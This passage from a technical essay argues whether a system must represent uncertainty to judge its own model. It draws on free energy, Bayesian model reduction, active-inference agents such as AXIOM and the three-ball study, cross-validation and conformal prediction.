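If the mean is 0.5, complexity is 0.44 nats when σ is 0.5, 1.93 when σ is 0.1 and 4.23 when σ is 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction in σ adds about 2.3 nats, without limit. Accuracy cannot offset this increase, because it cannot exceed the log-likelihood of the best-fitting value, which is finite in any ordinary model. Free energy therefore goes to infinity as σ approaches zero, even if the distribution is centred on exactly the right value.

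The penalty for precision can also be interpreted in terms of information, because a more exact number takes more digits to write down. Hinton and van Camp used this idea to train neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added noise to each weight to limit how much information it could hold, and adjusted the noise during training to balance that information against the network's errors.

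Point beliefs cause difficulties in machine learning, for example with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Some researchers had interpreted dropout as an approximate way of forming beliefs about the network's weights. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) points out that in one version these beliefs are confined to isolated points while the prior is continuous, so the divergence between them is undefined.

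Researchers had already proposed fixing this by blurring each point with a little noise or by rounding all values to a grid. Both methods give finite scores, but the scores depend on an arbitrary choice of noise level or grid spacing. With the bell-curve prior above, certainty that the value is 0.5 adds a penalty of 5.65 nats when the grid spacing is 0.01 and 7.95 nats when it is 0.001.

Hron and colleagues proved that as the noise shrinks and the grid gets finer, both repairs lead to the same score, once a constant that grows to infinity is subtracted. Engineers can use this score to compare sets of points, but it no longer bounds the evidence, so it is an unreliable guide to which prior is best. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users of dropout usually have to choose their priors by measuring errors on validation data held out from training.

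A language model's weights are point estimates too. If we treat them as a belief about the best weights and compare that belief with a smooth prior, its free energy is not finite, however well the model predicts text. This limitation applies only to the free energy formula, because the surprise that training computes at each token is still finite.

### Scoring a simpler model from a fuller one

Bayesian model reduction, which Friston and Penny set out in a 2011 paper, provides the best mathematical support for the claim that judging a model requires uncertainty. A researcher fits one full model to the data and then uses the results to score simpler versions of it without fitting them. Each simpler version has the same likelihood as the full model but a different prior, usually one that fixes some parameter at zero.

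To see how this works, let θ be the parameter, p(θ) the full model's prior and r(θ) the simpler model's prior. The evidence for the simpler model is the average of p(o|θ) under r(θ). By Bayes' rule, p(o|θ) equals p(θ|o)p(o)/p(θ). Substituting this into the average and dividing by the full model's evidence gives

evidence for simpler model / evidence for full model = ∫ p(θ|o) × [r(θ)/p(θ)] dθ

The right-hand side is the new prior divided by the old one, averaged over the full model's posterior. The likelihood has dropped out, so the calculation no longer needs the data. If the simpler model fixes the parameter at zero, the average reduces to the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero, which is called the Savage–Dickey ratio. *Efficient Posterior Probability Mapping Using Savage-Dickey Ratios* gives an intuitive explanation. If zero is more plausible after seeing the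 data than before, the evidence favours dropping the parameter.

For example, suppose two forecasters use models that adjust the expected rainfall for wind direction, and each wonders whether to drop the adjustment. Both start with a bell-curve prior for its size, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After studying their records, both have a posterior mean of 0.5. The forecaster with a short record has a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, and the forecaster with a long record has one of 0.1. The log evidence for dropping the adjustment is

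ln(1/σ) − μ²/2σ²

This is 0.69 − 0.50 = +0.19 for the short record and 2.30 − 12.50 = −10.2 for the long one. The short record therefore favours dropping the adjustment by about 1.2 to 1, while the long record favours keeping it by about 27,000 to 1. The best estimate is 0.5 in both cases, so a forecaster who had stored only that number could not tell whether to keep the adjustment.

The two terms of the formula have opposite effects. The term ln(1/σ) measures how much the belief has narrowed from the prior, which is the complexity that dropping the parameter would remove. David MacKay used the widths of the prior and posterior in the same way in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* and called the resulting penalty the Occam factor. The other term depends on how many standard deviations the estimate is from zero, which is one for the short record and five for the long one.

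The two results have opposite signs, but they are not equally strong. Friston and Penny say that researchers usually require a difference in log evidence of three, or odds of about twenty to one, and +0.19 is far below that. An estimate of 0.5 can't give more than +0.19 with this prior, because the formula reaches its maximum when σ equals μ. In practice, then, the spread determines whether the result is too close to call or definitely favors keeping the adjustment. A firm case for dropping it would need an estimate much nearer zero, such as a mean and standard deviation of 0.02, which would give +3.4.

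The method works well in simulations. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018), in *Bayesian model reduction*, generated data from ten explanatory variables and fitted a model that also contained ten irrelevant ones. They scored thousands of simpler models in a few seconds. The procedure removed all ten irrelevant variables, but also one of the real ones, whose effect was too small to detect in the noise. The simplest model that explained the data adequately had the highest evidence, even though it had one variable fewer than the model that generated the data.

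The method can only compare simplified versions of the same full model, so it cannot detect that the full model leaves out the true process, a problem called misspecification. In their 2025 paper on artificial reasoning, Friston and colleagues add that the result is an approximation unless the full model's posterior is exact and the priors are conjugate, meaning that the prior and posterior have the same mathematical form.

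In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to asking whether a term should be dropped from a model. He criticises calculations that give, say, a 60% probability that a coefficient is exactly zero, and would rather keep the term and shrink it towards zero. But this approach also needs a measure of reliability, to determine how far to shrink. In the forecasting example, the short record alone gives an estimated adjustment of 0.67, which the prior reduces to 0.5, while the long record gives 0.505, which the prior barely changes. Gelman's objection is a good reason to doubt that the forecasters should ask whether to drop the adjustment, but they would still need the spread.

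### Where the spread has to be

The two forecasters have the same prior and the same best estimate, but their evidence ratios differ by a factor of more than 30,000. No rule that uses only the prior and the best estimate could give the right ratio in both cases. Model reduction therefore requires the posterior spread, or something equivalent to it.

The spread does not have to be stored, however. A statistician who still had the records could calculate how probable those records were under each model and get the same +0.19 and −10.2 without first computing a posterior. That calculation averages over the full model's prior, so it still uses a distribution over the unknown adjustment. The posterior spread becomes essential only once the data are gone. Animals and robots can't store everything they sense, so they have a practical reason to keep track of their uncertainty.

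Other methods of judging models might not need a distribution over the unknowns. The evidence for a whole record is the product of the probabilities that a model gave to each observation in turn, so the clerk with the list of forecasts could compute it. One could also check errors on validation data, as users of dropout do. The equations for free energy neither require these methods nor rule them out.

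The equations also don't specify who has to hold the spread. In brain imaging, where model reduction is routine, the scientists, not the brain they are studying, hold the posterior and do the scoring. Researchers who describe an agent "as if" it had beliefs also have to choose which of its internal states count as the spread. De Vries says that the system's physics does not determine this choice, and that for artificial agents it is a design decision.

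Some designers let an agent use the spread of its own beliefs to score its model. Friston, Parr and Zeidman describe simulated agents that had to work out a hidden rule from the colours and positions of three circles. After each trial, the agents applied model reduction to what they had learned and removed connections that the evidence did not support. This pruning made their learning more efficient, and Friston and his co-authors compare it to the loss of connections in the brain during sleep.

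*AXIOM* (2025) describes a more ambitious agent, which learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. The agent maintains posteriors over its model's parameters. Every 500 frames, it uses a variant of model reduction, based on expected free energy, to decide which parts of the model to merge. Expected free energy extends the score to outcomes that the agent has not yet observed. With merging switched off, the agent's average total reward fell from 190 to 45 in the game Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. In Cross, the reward rose from −68 to −34, although the results varied widely between runs. *AXIOM* explains this rise by suggesting that merging parts of the model too early had left the agent with less reason to explore.

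## How an active-inference agent rates and tests its own model

An agent computes variational free energy by comparing its beliefs with an observation it has already made. When it is choosing an action, it has not yet observed the result, so it computes an expected free energy for each possible action by averaging over the observations that action might produce. It favours actions with low expected free energy.

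### Two readings of expected free energy

Let *u* be an action, *Q* the agent's beliefs about what would follow from it, and *P*(*o*|*c*) the agent's preferences. Active inference writes preferences as probabilities, so an agent likes an outcome to the extent that it gives it a high probability in advance. The expected free energy of the action is

G(u) = E_Q[ln Q(s|u) − ln Q(s|o,u) − ln P(o|c)]

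The first two terms compare the agent's belief about the hidden cause before and after it sees the outcome. Their average difference is the negative of the expected information gain. On this reading, expected free energy falls when an action is expected to give the agent information or bring about outcomes it prefers.

Bayes' rule gives the second reading. The ratio of Q(s|u) to Q(s|o,u) equals the ratio of Q(o|u) to P(o|s), and substituting this gives

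G(u) = KL[Q(o|u) ‖ P(o|c)] + E_Q[−ln P(o|s)]

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The other term, called ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the outcome would be even if the agent knew its cause.

Expected free energy depends partly on the agent's preferences, so a low value is a reason to choose an action but not evidence that the agent's model is true. Parr and Friston (2018) point out that in this formulation preferences affect which plans the agent considers likely, but lie outside its generative model. They compare expected free energy with a "generalised" free energy that makes preferences an explicit part of the model.

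### Why total uncertainty is a poor guide

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely and can run one of two tests. Test A returns the result of a fair coin toss, whichever hypothesis is true. Test B returns the number of the true hypothesis. The agent gives each possible result a 50% chance in both tests, so each test's result has an entropy (average surprise) of 0.693 nats. An agent that only looked for uncertain outcomes would have no reason to choose B over A.

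The information gain is the entropy of the predicted result minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. This is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 for test A and 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 for test B. If the agent has no preference between the results, both tests have zero risk. The ambiguity is 0.693 for test A and 0 for test B, so test B has the lower expected free energy.

A system that kept only its predictive distribution could not choose between the two tests, because that distribution is the same for both. It also needs a credence for each hypothesis and a record of what each one predicts, or some equivalent. This supports premises 2 and 3 when judging a model means choosing between tests.

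What the information is about also matters. Test A reveals how the coin landed but nothing about the hypotheses. If the agent's model treats the coin's position as a hidden state, test A offers 0.693 nats of information about that state. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows that valuing information about states can mislead an active-inference agent. When an agent can observe its state directly, the expected information gain about states equals the entropy of the predicted state, which includes pure noise. The paper proves that in some environments this term makes the agent lose reward at a constant rate indefinitely, even if it already knows how the environment works.

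Preferences can also outweigh curiosity. Suppose the agent's preferences give result 1 a probability of 0.9 and result 2 a probability of 0.1, and a third action guarantees result 1 but teaches the agent nothing. That action has a lower expected free energy than test B (0.105 against 0.511), so the agent skips the test. With milder preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, the third action scores 0.511 and test B scores 0.020, so the agent runs the test. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that active inference balances exploration against reward without the separate exploration rules common in reinforcement learning. The formula does put exploration and reward on one scale, but whoever sets the strength of the preferences still decides how much the agent explores.

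### The three-ball study

The standard terms in expected free energy cover information about hidden states and about a model's parameters. In their 2025 paper on artificial reasoning, Friston and colleagues add a term for information about which model is right.

A simulated guessing game tests the idea. On each trial there are three balls, each red, green or blue, and the agent can look at only one at a time. It can also name a colour and find out whether it is correct. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. Each trial lasts six time steps, and the next one starts with new random colours.

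The agent knows how the game works except for the rule. Its designers supply 81 candidate rules (3 × 3³), including the true one. In each candidate, one ball is the cue, and each of its three possible colours is linked to one of the three balls. This list greatly narrows the search, because there would be 2^432 possible rules if any combination of colours, gaze and choice could count as correct or incorrect.

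The agent counts how often each combination has led to each kind of feedback. The counts start as an average over the 81 rules. After new feedback, the agent scores every rule by applying Bayesian model reduction to the counts. The rules start with equal probability, so their probabilities after the feedback are proportional to their evidence.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each rule starts with a count of 1 for the feedback it predicts in some situation and 1/32 for the opposite feedback. One rule predicts "correct", another predicts "incorrect", and the feedback is "correct". The first rule gave this a probability of 32/33 and the second gave it 1/33, so the odds shift by a factor of 32 in favour of the first. If the agent repeats the choice in the same situation and gets the same feedback, the odds shift only by a further factor of 1.9, because the second rule's counts now include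 the earlier result. The agent would learn more from a new situation in which the rules disagree.

To choose its next move, the agent predicts the feedback from each available action and estimates how much that feedback would change the probabilities of the 81 rules. It adds the information it expects to gain about the parameters and about the colours of the balls. While searching for the rule, it has no preference for correct answers, so it guesses at almost every opportunity. It looks only one move ahead, because looking further would require it to simulate its own learning.

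The search ends when the log odds of the leading rule against all the others combined reach 16 nats, or nearly 9 million to 1. The agent then adopts that rule, begins to prefer correct answers and avoid incorrect ones, and plans two moves ahead. In the game that Friston and colleagues illustrate in detail, this happened on trial 18.

Over 64 games, the full agent took an average of 19.4 trials to settle on a rule, while an agent that sought information only about the colours took 28.5. Their average scores (correct answers minus incorrect ones) were 150 and 89.2, respectively. An agent that sought no information failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games, and its average score was 51.

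These comparisons remove the information gain about rules and about parameters together, so they do not isolate the new term's contribution. Friston and colleagues removed only the new term in one illustrative game, and two rules were still plausible after 32 trials. They suggest that seeking information about parameters eliminates many bad rules early, while the new term helps separate the last few.

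In one of the 64 games, the full agent chose the wrong rule after only six trials. Friston and colleagues treat this as an occasional case of jumping to conclusions. But if the agent's probabilities had been accurate, an error at odds of 9 million to 1 would almost never occur in 64 games. The error suggests that the agent's odds can greatly overstate the evidence.

Friston and colleagues did not run a different kind of learner on the task, but they calculate that even one that could see all three balls might need about 500 random trials to cover the 108 combinations of colours and responses. However, that learner would not have the list of 81 rules. They also make the stronger claim that "one cannot learn to be curious". They argue that the value of an observation depends on the agent's current beliefs, so no fixed mapping from observations to actions can capture it.

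This is true of a mapping that uses only the current observation. But an agent's beliefs depend only on its starting assumptions and its history, so a network that received the whole history as input could, in principle, learn which action would be most informative. It might have to encode something equivalent to uncertainty, but training could produce that encoding without anyone building it in.

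### Confidence in one's own plans

The three-ball agent compares alternative models. In other active-inference proposals, the agent keeps a running estimate of how much to trust the model it is already using.

One of these, by Hesp and colleagues, concerns the agent's action model, the part that predicts what its actions will achieve. Suppose an agent is considering two plans with expected free energies (G) of 1 and 2. It makes the probability of each plan proportional to *e*^(−γG), where γ is the precision of its action model. If γ is 1, the agent gives the better plan a 73% chance. If γ is 3, it gives that plan 95%, and if γ is 0.2, only 55%. The higher the precision, the more the agent relies on its own ranking of the plans.

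The agent has to estimate this precision, and according to *Born to act*, the estimate is inversely related to expected free energy averaged over the plans. With the 73% and 27% probabilities above, the average is 1.27. If new evidence shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the average falls to 1.10 and the agent becomes more confident. If they shift to 50% each, it rises to 1.50 and the agent becomes less confident. Hesp and colleagues call the signal behind these changes affective charge, and link it to positive and negative feelings. *Born to act* describes it as the agent's "subjective fitness". *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* notes that a computer simulation has tested the process, but that the neural mechanisms that could carry it out are unclear.

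This estimate lets an agent doubt its plans before it sees their results. It is a kind of second-order uncertainty because it concerns the reliability of the agent's own evaluations. But it can be a poor guide to whether the agent's model is accurate. If a sailor correctly predicts that every available course leads into a storm, all of the courses have a high expected free energy, so the sailor's confidence would be low even though the model is accurate.

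In related proposals, the agent rates its progress instead. *Losing Ourselves* describes an agent that compares how quickly it is reducing its errors with how quickly it expected to. An earlier paper, *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, defines feeling good or bad by whether free energy is falling or rising. By that definition, a poor model that is improving gets a positive rating, while an excellent model that has stopped improving gets a neutral one. An agent could use such signals to decide when to change its approach, but they don't measure the evidence for its model.

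### A model of precision

*A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) proposes adding a "hyper-model" to active inference, as part of a theory of consciousness. Active inference usually describes the brain as a hierarchy, in which lower layers deal with details such as edges and higher layers with objects and situations. Each layer's signals have a precision that determines how much they influence other layers. The hyper-model's hidden states encode and control these precisions across the whole hierarchy.

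For example, suppose a driver judges a junction to be 50 metres away by sight but 80 metres away from memory of the road. In clear weather, the visual estimate has a standard deviation of 5 metres and the memory estimate 10, so weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of 56 metres. In fog, the visual standard deviation might rise to 20 metres, which would move the combined estimate to 74. A hyper-model that detected the fog could reduce the precision of all distant visual signals at once, before each had produced errors.

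The hyper-model in *A beautiful loop* would therefore also support doubt, and could cover much more than the choice of plans. The system would use it to determine which parts of its model to rely on in current conditions. However, adjusting the weights within a model is different from comparing the model with a rival, as the three-ball agent does. The hyper-model can also be wrong. If it represented fog as clear weather, the driver would rely too much on what they could see and feel confident doing so.

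*Consciousness in active inference* goes further and claims that estimating the precision of one's own action model underpins conscious experience. The argument about judging models does not depend on this claim, because an agent could use such an estimate to control its behaviour even if the claim is false.

### AXIOM against deep reinforcement learning

The three-ball agent received its model of the game and had to find only one rule. The agent in *AXIOM* starts from the pixels on a screen. The paper compares it with two deep reinforcement-learning systems, which are neural networks that learn from reward by trial and error. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a world model.

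All three systems played ten games for 10,000 steps each. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs, along with the results for a version of AXIOM that did not seek information.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
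| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM averaged higher scores than both rivals in six games, with very large leads in Gold and Hunt. It tied with the better rival in Aviate and Jump and came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes its results as higher or "on par" in every game. Some of the differences are uncertain, especially in Impact, where results varied widely between runs. In a longer test of 100,000 steps, BBF eventually matched AXIOM's 10,000-step score in Hunt, while both rivals levelled off below AXIOM's score in Gold.

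AXIOM also had fewer parameters, at most 1.6 million, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, while BBF took 135 and DreamerV3 took 221.

These results show that an agent that maintains posteriors over its parameters can learn some games very quickly, but not that the posteriors are the reason. AXIOM assumes from the start that a scene consists of objects that move along simple paths and occasionally interact, and its designers built the test games to have these features. When they also fixed the distance at which objects interact, instead of having AXIOM learn it, the average reward rose in nine of the ten games. DreamerV3's world model represents probabilities too, so the comparison is not between a system that represents uncertainty and one that doesn't.

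*AXIOM* acknowledges that its agent has not yet attempted the complicated control tasks typical of reinforcement-learning research. Later in 2025, *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* still cited better planning in "simplified Atari-style games" as the evidence for AXIOM.

### When seeking information helps

Removing information gain raised AXIOM's average reward in eight of the ten games. *AXIOM* attributes this to collisions, which are informative at first, so a curious agent has several and is penalized for them. The difference was greatest in Cross, where the player has to cross a busy road. Without information gain, the agent stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. It scored better by avoiding cars but never learned to reach the other side.

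The designers expect information gain to matter more in games that are harder to explore. They set its weight to 0.1 by hand, the kind of tuning Wen hopes active inference can avoid.

Kandemir and Çelikok give a mathematical reason a fixed weight can fail. They compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning method that explores actions whose value could plausibly be higher than estimated. Both agents hold the same posterior over how the environment responds to their actions. When both are simplified to always take the highest-scoring action, they differ only in how they use that posterior to explore.

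After *N* visits to a situation, the likely error in an action's estimated value shrinks as 1/√*N*, but the information gain shrinks faster, as 1/*N*. Going from 100 visits to 10,000 reduces the likely error by a factor of 10 and the information gain by a factor of 100. The information gain can therefore become too small to drive exploration while the estimate is still badly wrong. After an unlucky start, the agent may permanently abandon the best action.

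Taking the square root of the information gain, with suitable scaling, solves this problem. If the goal stays the same, the corrected agent has a somewhat weaker performance guarantee than Bayes-UCBVI. If an adversary can choose new goals in response to the agent's data, the corrected agent has the stronger guarantee, because what it has learned about the environment is useful for any goal. These guarantees are for the worst case, so they do not predict performance in a typical game. But they show that two agents with identical uncertainty can benefit from it to very different degrees.

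An experiment from outside active inference found more benefit from curiosity. *OPINE-World* (2026) tests a system that builds programs to model the games in ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that partly inspired the three-ball study. Across 25 games, the full system averaged 78.40, compared with 58.16 when the researchers removed the layer that directs its exploration. In a shorter test of 400 actions per game, the scores were 65.97 with the layer and 52.96 without it. Adding occasional random exploration to the reduced system did not help, and that version scored only 39.49.

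### What the ablations remove

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. When Friston and colleagues switch off information gain, their agent still keeps its counts and can work out the probabilities of the 81 rules, but it stops using them to decide what to observe. AXIOM without information gain also keeps its posteriors. These experiments measure the effect of using uncertainty to explore, and a system could represent uncertainty without using it that way.

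*AXIOM*'s experiment without merging removes a different use of the posteriors. The large losses in Gold and Hunt show that merging parts of the model helps in those games, but *AXIOM* does not compare its method with a simpler one, such as merging parts that make similar predictions. *OPINE-World* removes a whole exploration layer, so its result does not separate the value of an uncertainty estimate from the value of everything else the layer does.

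In an agent that learns by counting, the total counts represent uncertainty and also control how fast the agent learns, as they did for the forecasters with short and long records. This makes it hard to remove only the represented uncertainty, because deleting the totals would also damage learning.

A better experiment would leave learning alone and alter only what the planner receives. The experimenter could shuffle the totals between situations while preserving the proportions, so that the planner still had the right best estimates but the wrong uncertainty about them. If performance fell, accurate uncertainty would explain part of the gain. A second experiment could replace the posteriors with point estimates and a well-tuned learning rate, while keeping AXIOM's assumptions about objects or the three-ball agent's list of rules. Neither Friston and colleagues nor *AXIOM* reports either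 experiment.

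## Judging a model without representing uncertainty

AXIOM and the three-ball agent both have uncertainty built in, so experiments on them can't show whether a system must represent uncertainty to judge a model. According to premises 2 and 3, it must. A direct way to test those premises is to look for methods that judge models without representing uncertainty.

### Scoring single-number predictions

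The simplest method is to set some data aside while building a model and measure the model's errors on that data (its held-out error). When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into several parts, build the model once for each part with that part left out, and average the errors on the omitted parts. Both methods need only predictions and outcomes, and the predictions can be single numbers.

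Suppose the noon temperature on three days is 14, 17 and 12 degrees. Anna predicted 15, 15 and 13, for an average squared error of 2. Ben predicted 17, 16 and 9, for an average of 6.3. Anna did better, although neither indicated how confident they were.

But the choice of score can change the ranking. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A statistician knew how the values were generated and forecast the true average for each day, while an optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which in this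 simulation was less than half the average. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which quantity forecasters should report.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that squared error contains a hidden assumption about uncertainty. If a forecaster's predictive distribution is a bell curve (a Gaussian) with standard deviation σ, an error of size *e* has a surprise of

½ ln(2πσ²) + e²/(2σ²)

With σ fixed, the total surprise is a constant plus a multiple of the total squared error. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) gives an exact correspondence of this kind for the classical error measures. On this view, ranking forecasts by squared error already treats them as Gaussian distributions with the same spread.

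The reply shows that the evaluation can be read probabilistically, but not that the evaluator needs that reading. Anna beats Ben for any value of σ, so the ranking doesn't depend on the spread. It doesn't depend on the bell shape either, because forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error for any distribution with finite variance. The Gaussian is like the beliefs researchers attribute to neurons when they describe the neurons "as if" they were making inferences.

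How seriously to take an error depends on the declared spread. An error of 3 degrees gives a log loss of 5.42 nats if the spread is 1 degree and 2.52 if it is 3. An error at least that large should occur in about one forecast in 370 under the narrow spread, so it is a reason to suspect the model, but in about one in three under the wide spread. The spread also determines how strongly the outcomes support one forecaster over another. If Anna is wrong by 2 degrees and Ben by 3, the outcome is about 12 times as likely under Anna's forecast as under Ben's with a spread of 1 degree, but only 1.3 times as likely with a spread of 3. Squared error can therefore rank models without a spread, but it can't show whether the best one is good or whether its lead is meaningful.

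### Evidence as a running score

Model evidence is defined as an average over the model's unknowns, but it also equals the product of the probabilities the model gives to each observation in turn, given the earlier ones. Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, and the model starts by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It gives the first head a probability of 1/2. After one head, it gives another head 2/3, and after two heads, it gives tails 1/4. The product is 1/12. Averaging directly over the unknown chance of heads, θ, gives the same result, since the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1 is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12. A clerk who recorded each prediction before the toss could therefore calculate the evidence by multiplying the probabilities given to the actual outcomes, without knowing about the prior.

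The predictions still came from a model that averages over θ. After two heads, a learner that kept only the best-fitting frequency would put the chance of heads at 100% and the chance of tails at 0. The clerk can score this learner too, but its surprise is infinite when the third toss lands tails, and later correct predictions can't offset it.

A simple repair is to add 1 to the number of heads and 1 to the number of tails before calculating the frequency. This gives the same predictions as the uniform prior, and a programmer might adopt it as a rule of thumb without thinking about priors. But the learner has to keep the counts, not just the frequency. The best-fitting frequency is 100% after two heads in two tosses and after 200 heads in 200 tosses, but the rule gives another head a probability of 75% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. The number of tosses acts as a posterior spread,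 although nobody designed it to, as with the forecasters' short and long records.

Another option is to keep all the data and retrain. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, did this with ordinary neural networks, which have a single value for each weight. They trained a network on the first part of a set of labelled images, recorded the negative log probability it gave the labels in the next part, retrained it on everything so far, and repeated this through the whole set. They compared the total with the free-energy score of networks that had a bell curve for each weight. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, the single-value networks scored 45,300 bits and the networks with uncertain weights scored 89,000. Guessing at random would score 166,000. On 60,000 handwritten digits, the totals were 4,100 and 22,200.

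In these tests, the method without a distribution over weights scored much better, which shows that a researcher can compute a good substitute for model evidence without one. The tests don't show that averaging over the weights is a bad idea, because the free-energy score is only an upper bound on the surprise that exact averaging would give, and the bound may have been loose. The single-value networks also gave probabilities for the labels, so they still represented some uncertainty. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same running total to measure a network's complexity, as the extra surprise the network accumulates while learning, above the level it settles at.

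### How evidence relates to cross-validation

Fong and Holmes (2019) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log evidence is exactly the sum of cross-validation scores, one for each number of observations left out, from one to the whole dataset. The score for leaving out *p* observations is found by predicting each of them from the observations that remain, then averaging the log probabilities over every possible choice of what to leave out. For the three coin tosses, the average surprise is 0.924 when one toss is left out, 0.868 for two and 0.693 for all three. These add up to 2.485, which is −ln(1/12), the negative log evidence.

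They also prove that, if the order of the data carries no information, the log predictive probability is the only scoring rule of this kind whose total doesn't depend on the order. This is probably the best argument for premise 1. Blier and Ollivier's networks might have received a different total if the images had come in another order, which is a drawback in a measure of how well a model suits the data. However, this is only a reason to prefer evidence to other scores, which are still ways of judging a model.

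The same result also shows a weakness. When all the data are left out, the predictions depend entirely on the prior, and this part of the total counts as much as any other. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points around a sloping line and compared a model with a slope to one without. The evidence favoured the correct model by about 13 to 1 with a moderate prior on the slope, but favoured the wrong one by about 7 to 1 with a very wide prior. When they scored the predictions only after the models had learned from some of the data, the correct model scored better with every prior they tried.

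Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that this is more than a problem of badly chosen priors. Evidence measures how probable the data were before the model learned anything, but someone using a trained model cares how well it will predict new data. In the earlier coin example, 40 heads in 70 tosses favoured the fair-coin model over the flexible one by about 3.3 to 1. If the coin's true chance of heads is 4/7, though, the flexible model will now predict better. After those 70 tosses it gives heads a probability of about 57%, so its average surprise at future tosses is 0.683 nats, against 0.693 for the fair-coin model. The evidence still penalises the flexible model for predictions it made before it had learned from the tosses, which are irrelevant to how well it predicts now.

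Lotfi and colleagues show that in some comparisons, neural networks with higher estimated evidence predict new data worse. They partly remedy this by dropping the early terms from the running total, much as Fong and Holmes do. The white paper's claim that a system needs to optimise only model evidence is therefore too strong. Evidence works well for comparing hypotheses as they stood before the data, but a held-out score can be better for choosing between trained models.

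### Error ranges from past errors

Held-out errors can also provide a warning before an outcome is known. Conformal prediction turns any predictor's past errors into a range for its next prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method for practitioners.

Suppose a weather office has a program that predicts one noon temperature a day. The office compares its predictions with the outcomes on 99 days that played no part in building the program. It sorts the 99 errors by size, ignoring their direction, and takes the 90th smallest, say 4 degrees. From then on, it reports each prediction as a range of 4 degrees either way. That range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true temperature.

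The proof assumes that the new day and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for *n* past errors and a target of 90%, the office should take the error ranked 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

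The predictor itself needs no notion of uncertainty, and it doesn't need to be accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on the errors being exchangeable, not on the model being correct. A program that predicted 15 degrees every day would get the same guarantee, with a wider range. So someone can put a reliable figure on a model's errors even if the model doesn't represent its own uncertainty.

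But the guarantee holds only on average over all days. Suppose half of the days are calm and half are stormy, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on stormy ones. A single range that covers 90% of days has to extend about 3.85 degrees either way. It covers almost every calm day but only 80% of the stormy ones, so it is too wide when the program is reliable and too narrow when it isn't. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible. The exceptions require further assumptions or uselessly wide ranges.

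In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton (2026) calculates what the office loses by using a single distribution of its past errors every day. Its average surprise exceeds the best achievable with the same predictions by the information that the day's conditions carry about the error. In the example of calm and stormy days, the loss is about 0.19 nats per day. A gambler who knew which days were stormy could increase a stake by about 20% a day by betting at the office's odds. Collecting more past errors would not reduce the office's loss.

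To avoid the loss, the office needs a spread that varies with the conditions. Cotton points out that an engineer can easily add one by dividing each past error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be in similar weather, so that the range widens in storms. But someone or something must then keep an estimate of how reliable the program is on each kind of day, which is much closer to what Friston means when he says that a system should know what it doesn't know.

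### Testing a network from outside

Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty in a network's weights after training has finished. The method Highfield reported comes from *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026). A small change to the trained weights quickly worsens the network's fit to its training data in some directions, but makes little difference in many more. The method finds the few most sensitive directions and places a bell curve along each, narrower where the fit worsens faster. It then draws random weights from these curves, runs the network with each draw, and uses the spread of the predictions as its estimate of uncertainty.

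Edeling and Coveney tried this on a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from eight properties of the mixture. They wanted ranges to contain 90% of the held-out results. With the standard Bayesian formula, which narrows the bell curves as training data accumulate, the ranges contained only about 60%, even with 50 directions. When they changed the formula so that more data no longer narrowed the curves, three directions were enough to reach 90%.

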